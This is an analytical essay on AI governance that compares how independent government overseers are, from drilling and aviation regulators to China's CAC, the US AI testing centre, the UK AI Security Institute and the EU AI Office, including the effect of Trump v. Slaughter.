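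The leasing and safety staff worked side by side, so one could have crowded out the other, but Carrigan blames politicians more than the agency's structure for what happened there. Congress gave companies tax relief for deep-water drilling in 1995, and in 2006 told the agency to try to lease almost six million acres within a year. In the agency's first 13 years, its staff testified at more than 20 congressional hearings that had regulation as a main subject, but in the next 15 years they testified at only one.

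He is convincing on revenue but less so on leasing. The political pressure reached the regulators through the leasing targets, and Congress would have found it harder to set such targets for an agency that did not sell leases. But politicians can still influence a separate regulator. The new safety bureau tightened the rules for controlling wells in 2016, and the next administration loosened some of them in 2019. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

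### Boeing's employees as inspectors

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, also used to have a duty to promote flying. Congress removed most of that language from its mandate in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, in October 2018 and March 2019, therefore happened when the agency's official priority was safety.

The conflict between commercial and safety goals had moved inside Boeing. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees carry out some checks on its behalf, and from 2009 Boeing ran a unit of these employees, paying them and managing their careers. They knew a new jet's delivery date as well as their managers did, but could not know whether a longer review would prevent a crash. In a 2016 Boeing survey that House investigators later obtained, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure.

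For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the nose down on a signal from a single sensor. The FAA delegated much of the software's safety assessment to Boeing, which later made the software far more powerful without making sure the FAA's experts understood the change. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

The FAA also made mistakes. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the jets keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, later than China and Europe. The agency had an estimate of the accidents it could prevent, so difficulty in measuring safety cannot be the whole explanation.

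Congress left the FAA intact this time. A law of December 2020 required the agency to approve the members of Boeing's unit individually, barred companies from interfering with them and made manufacturers disclose changes to software like this. In 2019 the FAA's acting head had told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year. Governments face the same temptation to delegate with AI, since developers already run most of the tests on their own models and employ the people who know how.

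### Carrigan's 144 agencies

People study these agencies because of disasters, so mixed agencies whose industries avoided them get little attention. Disasters also happen under single-purpose agencies, as Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes show. The cases support the claim that a mixed mandate can distort particular decisions, such as the Detroit permit, but they only suggest that mixed agencies do worse in general.

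Carrigan tested the general claim with data that did not depend on disasters. Between 2002 and 2008 the White House budget office graded nearly every federal programme. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and used the part of each grade that measured, on a scale of 0 to 100, whether the programme met its goals. He then averaged these scores for each agency, giving bigger programmes more weight. He classed an agency as mixed if it had at least one programme that regulated and at least one that did something else.

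| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agree that they know how their work relates to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulates only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The mixed agencies scored about 24 per cent lower than the pure regulators and 15 per cent lower than the agencies that did not regulate. They scored nine points lower than all the others, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2 per cent of the time. The gap was about nine and a half points after Carrigan controlled for funding and for either an agency's political leaning or its department.

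However, the mixed agencies did about equally badly at both kinds of work, averaging 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on their other programmes. If they had been neglecting regulation in favour of growth, the other programmes should have scored better. Confusion among staff about the agency's goals explained only about 14 per cent of the gap. Carrigan also tested six other kinds of programme in combination with any others. Only services that federal staff provide directly were associated with significantly lower scores, so regulation is unusual but not unique in being hard to combine with other work.

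The grades are a weak measure of safety. The White House graded its own agencies, and under George W. Bush agencies with a conservative reputation scored noticeably higher. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted in a review that a regulator could score well by efficiently doing something harmful. There were also only 11 pure regulators. The biggest limitation for AI is that "mixed" covered agencies with any second job, including handing out research grants, so the grades provide little evidence about agencies that promote the companies they regulate. Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), comes closer to this question. It finds that agencies with more programmes do worse largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms, such as both helping and inspecting a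 company.

### What a split can lose

Carrigan doesn't conclude that governments should always separate the jobs. Jobs with conflicting goals can still depend on each other's daily work. The drilling agency was itself created to fix an earlier split. Before 1982, one Interior bureau planned and sold offshore leases while another supervised the drilling and collected the revenue. Applications piled up while the bureaus argued over jurisdiction, companies took oil without reporting it, and the government lost several hundred million dollars a year. The House Appropriations Committee welcomed the merger because the division had often caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

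After the merger, the people who chose where to drill, sold the leases and wrote the safety conditions could share one environmental study, and geologists could help the regulators understand what lay under a rig. In its plan for the 2010 split, Interior called the separation "complicated and demanding" because these tasks were so intertwined.

Separating units inside one agency can also break these links. The revenue office was so cut off from the offshore staff that regulators failed to give its auditors the revised production reports they needed. Carrigan uses a formal model to argue that staff who handle both goals together may sacrifice one to the other, while separated staff may miss information the other group has. A government therefore has to judge which loss would be worse.

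In frontier AI, promoters and regulators would mostly share knowledge of the companies. A ministry that helps a developer find land and electricity for a data centre will probably hear about its next large model well before an outside regulator does. It may also know which engineers to call when a test goes wrong. A law requiring developers to report large training runs would replace some of this knowledge, with much less risk to the tester's judgement. The tests need little from the people who promote the industry, so separating promotion from testing should have fewer drawbacks than it did in offshore oil, where both sides relied on the same geological knowledge.

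### Ministries with two jobs in AI

China's leaders present growth and safety as one task. Zhang Linghan, a Beijing law professor, titled an article on the 2023 rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", a phrase common in Party circles. An official who believes this can count almost any growth policy as safety work. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which the NDRC coordinates, also sets a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027, but no comparable target for safety.

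Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in Chinese policy, in which leaders loosen control to get growth when they think the country is behind in technology and tighten it when they feel strong. Since early 2025 the signals have been mixed, because Chinese models looked strong while the economy looked weak. This fits Carrigan's account of the drilling agency, in which politicians set the balance between promotion and policing and the agency followed. MIIT and the NDRC could therefore quickly start to take safety seriously if the leadership wanted it, as the State Council's call for testing in June 2026 suggests, but they could drop it just as quickly.

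The US Commerce Department has the most direct conflict. In July 2025 Trump ordered it to run a programme that helps companies sell complete packages of American AI abroad, from chips to models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, is thus responsible for both promoting American AI and testing it. When he renamed the testing centre, he promised that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", as ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development* reported. In September 2025 the centre found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were weaker and less secure than American ones, and Lutnick announced the result as proof that American AI dominates. The finding may well have been right, but a centre whose results help to sell American products will have trouble convincing foreign buyers. It would also be in a difficult position if it found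 a serious flaw in a model that the department was helping to export.

The Fable 5 order of June 2026 complicates this picture. Commerce cut off a leading American product within about a day of hearing of a danger, which an agency devoted to promotion would be unlikely to do. The order came from Commerce's export control officials, whose job is to keep technology from adversaries and who have little reason to care about sales. So one department can contain people with opposite incentives, and what it does depends on which of them the secretary listens to. Separating the centre from the export programme would protect the centre's findings but wouldn't make anyone act on them.

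In Britain, the conflict lies with the technology department's ministers, who are responsible for both promoting and policing the industry. Their institute has few ways to go easy on a company because it cannot punish one. On the day they renamed the institute in February 2025, ministers also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. A minister who is both a customer and a champion of the industry might delay an embarrassing report or decline to ask for new powers. If Parliament ever gives the institute a veto, the Detroit reactor is a reason to worry about this conflict, because Strauss made his public promise before his agency had finished its review.

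The EU's AI Office has some units for safety and compliance and others that support European research and adoption. This is similar to the drilling agency's separate revenue office, which did keep one job from crowding out the other. But the same commissioner is responsible for all of the AI Office's units, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses to help European companies compete. It left the duties on the most advanced models in place. Most of the companies with those duties are American, so enforcing them does little harm to European industry. The conflict between the two jobs would be sharper if the office found a dangerous flaw in a model from Mistral, the French developer that European governments hope will rival the American companies.

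## What makes an overseer independent

Separating safety from promotion would not settle who can fire the safety official, cut her budget or stop her from publishing. An overseer has to be independent of both companies and political leaders. It has to be able to make decisions that companies dislike without losing its funding or its access to models, and to make decisions that the political leaders who appointed it dislike.

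An overseer can easily be independent of industry but not of politicians, or the reverse. CAC, China's internet regulator, fined Didi more than a billion dollars, yet it answers directly to the Party leadership. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, chooses its own managers, but the firms it regulates fund it. Making an overseer less dependent on one group can also make it more dependent on the other. Fees from AI developers would free a safety tester from yearly budget fights with politicians, but developers could then pressure the tester by withholding the fees.

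### Scoring independence on paper

The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi built the best-known measure of formal independence in 2002, adapting one that economists had designed for central banks. He read the laws that set up regulators in Western Europe and scored each agency from 0 to 1 on questions in five groups: the position of its head, the position of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over money and staff, and its powers. He then averaged the scores.

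Three of his questions cover the term, appointment and dismissal of an agency's head. A five-year term scores 0.6, appointment by government and parliament together scores 0.75, and protection from dismissal except for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.67. The members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would average 0.67, because they serve five years, need the Senate's approval and by law can lose their posts only for serious failings. Commerce's AI testing centre would score zero on all three, because one cabinet secretary appoints its director for no fixed term and can dismiss the director at will.

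If the reactor regulator's members lost their protection from dismissal, the average would fall only to 0.45. That understates the change, since a five-year term offers little protection to someone the president can fire at any time. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop raised a related objection in 2012, that existing indices fixed in advance how much each legal provision counted. They instead estimated from the data how much each provision reveals about an agency's overall independence, using the kind of statistical model that examiners use to find which questions best separate strong pupils from weak ones.

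An agency's legal independence may also be a poor guide to its independence in practice. In a second study in 2013, Hanretty and Koop judged independence in practice partly by how often agency heads left early, and found that formal independence was an important influence but not the only one. Martino Maggetti (2007), who considered independence from politicians and from regulated firms separately, found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Older agencies and those active in European networks of regulators tended to be more independent than their laws would suggest.

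Gilardi also found that governments gave more independence to regulators of markets such as telecoms and energy than to regulators of safety and health. His explanation is that governments give up control when they need others to believe a promise. For example, a company will not build a phone network if ministers may later force its prices down to please voters. An AI safety tester has no such investors to reassure, which may be why governments have been slow to protect its independence. The public and other governments have the most need to believe its results, but they have much less leverage than investors do.

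### CAC's two nameplates

CAC is hard to score on such an index because it is unclear which rules apply to it. When China reorganised its government in 2018, the State Council described CAC as "a single institution with two nameplates", the state regulator and the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, and placed it directly under the Party's Central Committee. In 2022, DigiChina could not find a public report of any meeting of that commission.

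The director's titles suggest that his Party role comes before his state role. CAC's website introduced Zhuang Rongwen as a deputy head of the Propaganda Department, then as head of the commission's office, and only then as director of CAC. Beijing Review's *New Cyberspace Affairs Head* (2018) reported his appointment using only the Party title. Trivium China's *CAC chief sharpens the focus on critical-infrastructure security* (2026) reported that he was still in charge in June, when he published an essay in a journal devoted to Xi Jinping's economic thought.

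Zhuang has kept his job for eight years, while the American testing centre has gone through two directors and an acting one in 2026 alone. That doesn't show that CAC is more independent, because a long tenure can mean either that nobody is able to remove an official or that nobody has wanted to. The case of Lu Wei, who held the job before Zhuang's predecessor, shows that the leadership is able to remove the head of CAC. When the Party expelled Lu in 2018, its inspectors accused him of corruption and disloyalty to the central leadership, and a court later sentenced him to 14 years in prison for taking bribes.

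CAC's Party status also makes its decisions hard to challenge. A company that disagrees with an ordinary Chinese ministry can ask for a formal reconsideration, sue, or request documents. In 2022 DigiChina could not tell whether any of these remedies worked against CAC, and found no lawsuit against the central body. In 2019 a court in Harbin held that the city's cyberspace office was not an administrative organ that could be sued, but the next year Shanghai's office defended a case, apparently without raising that objection, and won on other grounds. A company that disputed CAC's assessment of a data transfer abroad could only ask CAC to reassess it, and the second decision was final.

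CAC also published less about itself than other regulators. Unlike MIIT, it did not release its budget or accounts. It also did not publish its organisational structure or the yearly report on open information that state agencies must produce. China has revised some of the relevant laws since 2022, so a company may have better prospects now. But a developer that wanted to contest CAC's refusal to accept its chatbot's filing would probably face the same doubts.

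The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues in *The Didi Case and the Party's Influence over Data Enforcement* that CAC's fine on Didi rested mostly on the personal information law, which took effect in November 2021, although CAC punished conduct going back seven years. She thinks this broke the principle that laws do not apply to the past, but that is hard to check because the full decision is secret. In April 2021 China's market regulator, an ordinary State Council agency, had fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its dominance, more than twice Didi's fine, and had published the decision with its legal argument. Both companies paid, but only Alibaba's competitors could learn from the decision what the law required.

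Consolidation thus gave CAC a lot of power in dealing with companies and, after 2018, with most ministries. That power is uneven because local offices do much of the work. *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (Zhang, Xu and Liu) describes a county-level office in eastern China that lacked the technology and power to do its job by official means. CAC gained no power against the leadership, because everything that raised its rank came from the leadership. The commission's authority, Zhuang's Party posts and the approval of major security reviews all depend on the same few people, and CAC has nobody else to appeal to, whoever chairs the commission. Acharya (2026), in *Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)*, still names Xi as chair, though unnamed sources told reporters in 2024 that he had passed the post to Cai Qi, another top Party leader.

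Suppose CAC's technical staff concluded that a leading Chinese model was dangerous while the leadership was celebrating it as proof that China had caught up. They could report this to their superiors, but they have no known right to publish it, and CAC itself runs the censorship that would constrain any journalist who obtained the report. A defender of this arrangement could answer that direct access to the leadership matters more than independence, because leaders who hear about a danger early can act at once. That is true if the leaders want to hear about it and the officials are willing to tell them. Supporters of the White House's growing control over the American testing centre make much the same argument for direct access.

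### The American centre's year

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to direct its testing centre, then called CAISI. The department and its critics still disagree about what happened next. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from the Chinese Communist Party, says in a letter that the administration ousted Burns after four days and that many people blame its hostility to Anthropic (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's account, that Burns was still completing his entry paperwork when the department picked Chris Fall, a science official from Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns and said the department had gone in a different direction.

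On either account, the administration withdrew his appointment within days and gave no reason related to his competence. It could reasonably have cited a conflict of interest, since someone who has just left Anthropic might go easy on its models or be hard on its rivals'. Governments usually deal with this by requiring the official to sell shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer. Excluding everyone who has worked at a leading laboratory would rule out many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

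Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, says officials told the centre in June to pause its reports while the government carried out Trump's new executive order, which gave the NSA the lead on testing cyber abilities. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House. The centre could still test models and share results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

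There is a fair case for pausing publication of cyber findings, since a detailed account of which models can break into which systems might help attackers, and the government was about to set up a classified benchmark. But the pause need not cover other findings, and the centre had been publishing for months without any reported harm.

Two members of Congress from different parties objected. One of them, the Republican senator Ted Budd, addressed his letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He sent only a copy to the Commerce secretary, who is legally responsible for the centre, evidently because he thought Cairncross and Kratsios were making the decisions.

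Khanna wrote to the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 13 August. By then Fall had left after three months, and Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, would be its acting head. Khanna says in one place that Fall resigned and in another, citing press reports, that the White House ousted him. No public evidence shows which is right. Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the departures, the removal of testing agreements from the centre's website and the block on its reports.

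He also complained that the centre no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although Trump's own AI Action Plan had told it to study them and publish "as appropriate". The centre did still publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute in July. Work with a foreign partner may be harder to suppress, because the partner can publish its own half. It probably also helped that Kimi K3 is a Chinese model.

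By October the White House wanted authority over officials as well as a say over publication. According to Reuters, the three officials it planned to move would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, so one of the people who had stopped the reports would supervise some of the people who wrote them. In November ABC News reported that, according to two former officials, a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and the White House did not answer specific questions.

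An informal arrangement is harder to oversee than a formal one. Commerce answers to Congress for the centre, but the instructions come from the president's close advisers, who are much harder for Congress to question because presidents often refuse to let them testify. If a finding were removed, there might be no written order for a committee to request.

Supporters of the move say it will make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Their best evidence is the Fable 5 episode in June, when the centre's knowledge seems to have had little influence. If its leaders worked closer to the decision-makers, they might at least be present when the next such decision is made.

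The money had not arrived by November, but the greater difficulty is that the White House has its own stake in the results. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies that signed Trump's safety pact in September. A report that one of them had released a dangerous model would embarrass both the company and the president. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". The centre could have such experts and still advise the president if it had a legal right to publish its results, but nobody in the administration has proposed one.

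### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress used to protect agencies from this kind of pressure by putting several commissioners in charge, giving them fixed terms and letting the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court approved this design for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, and Congress copied it for dozens of other bodies.

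In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any failing, but said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overturned the 1935 decision.

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who cannot be responsible for officials he cannot remove. In 1935, the Court had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from removal by treating the agency's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the commission makes binding rules, hears cases and sues companies, and that all of this is executive power. He also denied that independence takes politics out of an agency,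 arguing that officials the president cannot fire often become more obedient to Congress.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the three dissenters that the ruling unsettled a practice dating to 1887, when Congress created the first modern independent agency. She predicted "chaos" as courts worked out which other officials the ruling covers. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, conceded that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them. He added that Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take that power back.

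The decision leaves a few kinds of official with some protection, or at least leaves their protection unsettled. The clearest example is the Federal Reserve's governors. In a separate case decided the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, stay in her job while her lawsuit continues. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that the vote was only five to four and describes the Fed's independence as intact "for now". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) interprets the ruling as upholding the governors' protection because of the Fed's distinct history. An AI regulator could not claim protection on that basis because it would have no comparable history.

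The Court did not say whether a president may directly fire lower-level officials appointed by a department head, or whether Congress may still protect them. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling could even affect ordinary civil servants. Job protection for staff may matter more to AI testing than protection for commissioners, because staff write the test reports.

The ruling also leaves a gap for bodies that use no executive power. According to the Court, an agency uses that power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A regulator that could block a model would clearly do so, and the president could fire its head at will. A body that only tested models volunteered by companies and published the results might not use executive power. Congress might be able to protect the head of such a body from removal, although nobody has tried this since the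 ruling. Giving the body the power to demand access to models would probably bring it back under the president's control.

Congress could also put the testers in the legislative branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. Because of that removal power, the Supreme Court held in 1986 that the official could not carry out a law on budget cuts. An AI testing office in the same position could report its findings without the White House's permission, but it could not issue orders. American law now seems to prevent a tester from having both independence and authority.

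For agencies with executive power, the Congressional Research Service lists weaker tools. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee. Congress can also require a minimum number of members before a commission acts, or a large majority for certain decisions, so that the president's party cannot act alone. For an AI regulator, Congress might require four votes out of five to clear a model that the staff had judged dangerous. Such rules slow an agency down, and a president can exploit some of them. When Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board no longer had the three members it needed to decide cases.

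The ruling probably affects the self-regulatory model indirectly. The president cannot fire FINRA's managers, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that the SEC commissioners who supervise FINRA may have lost their own protection. A president who controls the SEC can influence FINRA through it. That influence would be slower and more visible than a phone call to an office in Commerce, because the SEC has to consult the public on rule changes and its decisions can be challenged in court.

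### The Commission as enforcer and politician

The European Union has tried to protect many regulators from politics, though not the one that enforces its rules on frontier AI. The AI Act requires the national authorities that supervise AI products to act independently and without bias. The EU's Court of Justice went further on data protection. In 2010 it ruled that Germany had broken EU law by letting state governments supervise the authorities that oversee data protection in the private sector, because even the risk of political influence compromised those authorities' independence.

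The AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission, whose 27 commissioners decide collectively on any fine. The commissioners are also responsible for trade, industry and relations with Washington. By treaty they may not take instructions from any government, but they can still take each other's interests into account.

In September 2025, the European Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising business when the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected, reportedly because he feared American retaliation while a trade deal was still fragile. The Commission announced the fine of €2.95 billion a few days later, and Trump promptly threatened new tariffs. Because the delay was short and the fine was large, the case is better evidence that political objections can delay a fine than that they can stop one. Outsiders know about the objection only because officials talked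 to journalists, and they might not hear about a fine that the commissioners had quietly reduced.

Politicians can also push for action. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for technology, sent a public letter to Elon Musk, the owner of X, warning him about EU law on harmful content just before Musk interviewed Trump on the platform. The Commission later said that Breton had not agreed the letter with its president. After that, X could argue that the investigation against it was political.

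Critics therefore want a separate EU agency to enforce technology law. Germany made a similar proposal in the 1990s for a European cartel office modelled on its own, which would have taken competition cases away from the commissioners. Other governments and the Commission did not support it.

Defenders of the present system object on legal and practical grounds. Since a 1958 ruling, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the EU's institutions can delegate to bodies that the treaties don't mention. The court relaxed that limit in 2014, and the EU has since created an anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt that will supervise some financial firms directly. But setting up such a body takes years. The EU adopted the Frankfurt authority's founding law in 2024, and direct supervision will not start until 2028.

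The practical objection to a small agency is that it might be easier to bully. In December 2025, after the Commission fined X €120 million, the American government barred Breton and four European campaigners from entering the United States. The Commission can answer such pressure with trade measures, but the head of a specialist agency could not. This is a good reason to leave the final decision with the commissioners, but a weaker reason to let them make it in private. The AI Office could publish its recommendation before the commissioners vote, so anyone could see when they departed from it. Companies would object that publication harmed them before any finding was final, and the office would have to leave out their trade secrets.

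### Who holds which lever

The table describes each overseer as of late 2026, except that the evidence on CAC's finances dates from 2022. FINRA stands in for the AI standards body Demis Hassabis proposed, which does not exist yet.

| Overseer | Who appoints its head | Who can remove the head | Who pays | Who may stop publication | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | The Party leadership; the State Council then confirms the state title | The Party leadership | The state; CAC publishes no accounts | CAC and the Party leadership | The Party's cyberspace commission |
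| US testing centre (CAISSI) | The Commerce secretary | The Commerce secretary, in practice with the White House | Congress, year by year | Commerce; White House officials did so in June 2026 | The Commerce secretary and the president |
| UK AI Security Institute | The technology department | The department, under civil service rules | The Treasury, through the department | Ministers; companies can protect confidential material | Ministers |
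| EU AI Office | The Commission | The Commission, under EU staff rules | The EU budget | The Commission | The commissioners; EU courts can cancel a fine |
| FINRA-style body | Its own board | Its board; the SEC for serious misconduct | The firms it polices | Its board | The SEC, then the courts |

On paper, the British institute is almost as exposed as the American centre. Yet no minister is known to have removed the institute's head for political reasons or told it to stop publishing test results. The civil service explains part of the difference. British law requires the government to recruit officials on merit through open competition, and by convention ministers don't dismiss them. That protection has limits. In September 2022, Kwasi Kwarteng removed the Treasury's most senior official within days of becoming chancellor of the exchequer. Ministers have also been proud of the institute,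 and it has not yet published anything that hurt a company they were courting.

The column on publication matters most for a tester that has no power to give orders, because its findings are its only source of influence. None of the four public bodies has a legal right to publish a test result if its superiors object. Britain has granted such a right to its Office for Budget Responsibility, which has produced the official economic forecasts since 2010 but cannot change a tax or stop a spending plan. A 2011 law gives the office complete discretion over how it does its work, and the chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its chair.

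Kwarteng tested that arrangement too when he announced large tax cuts later that September without asking the office for a forecast. He could legally do this because he did not call the announcement a budget. Investors took the missing forecast as a bad sign, and the price of government debt fell so sharply that the Bank of England had to step in. Kwarteng lost his job within three weeks, and his successor published a full forecast in November.

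An AI tester could have the same legal protection for very little money, but ignoring its advice would not cause a reaction in the bond market. Ministers who ignored a budget forecast faced consequences within days, whereas a government that released a model against its tester's advice might face none for years, or until the first serious accident. Large customers and insurers could supply some of the missing pressure by refusing to deal with models that had failed a test, but only if the results are public.
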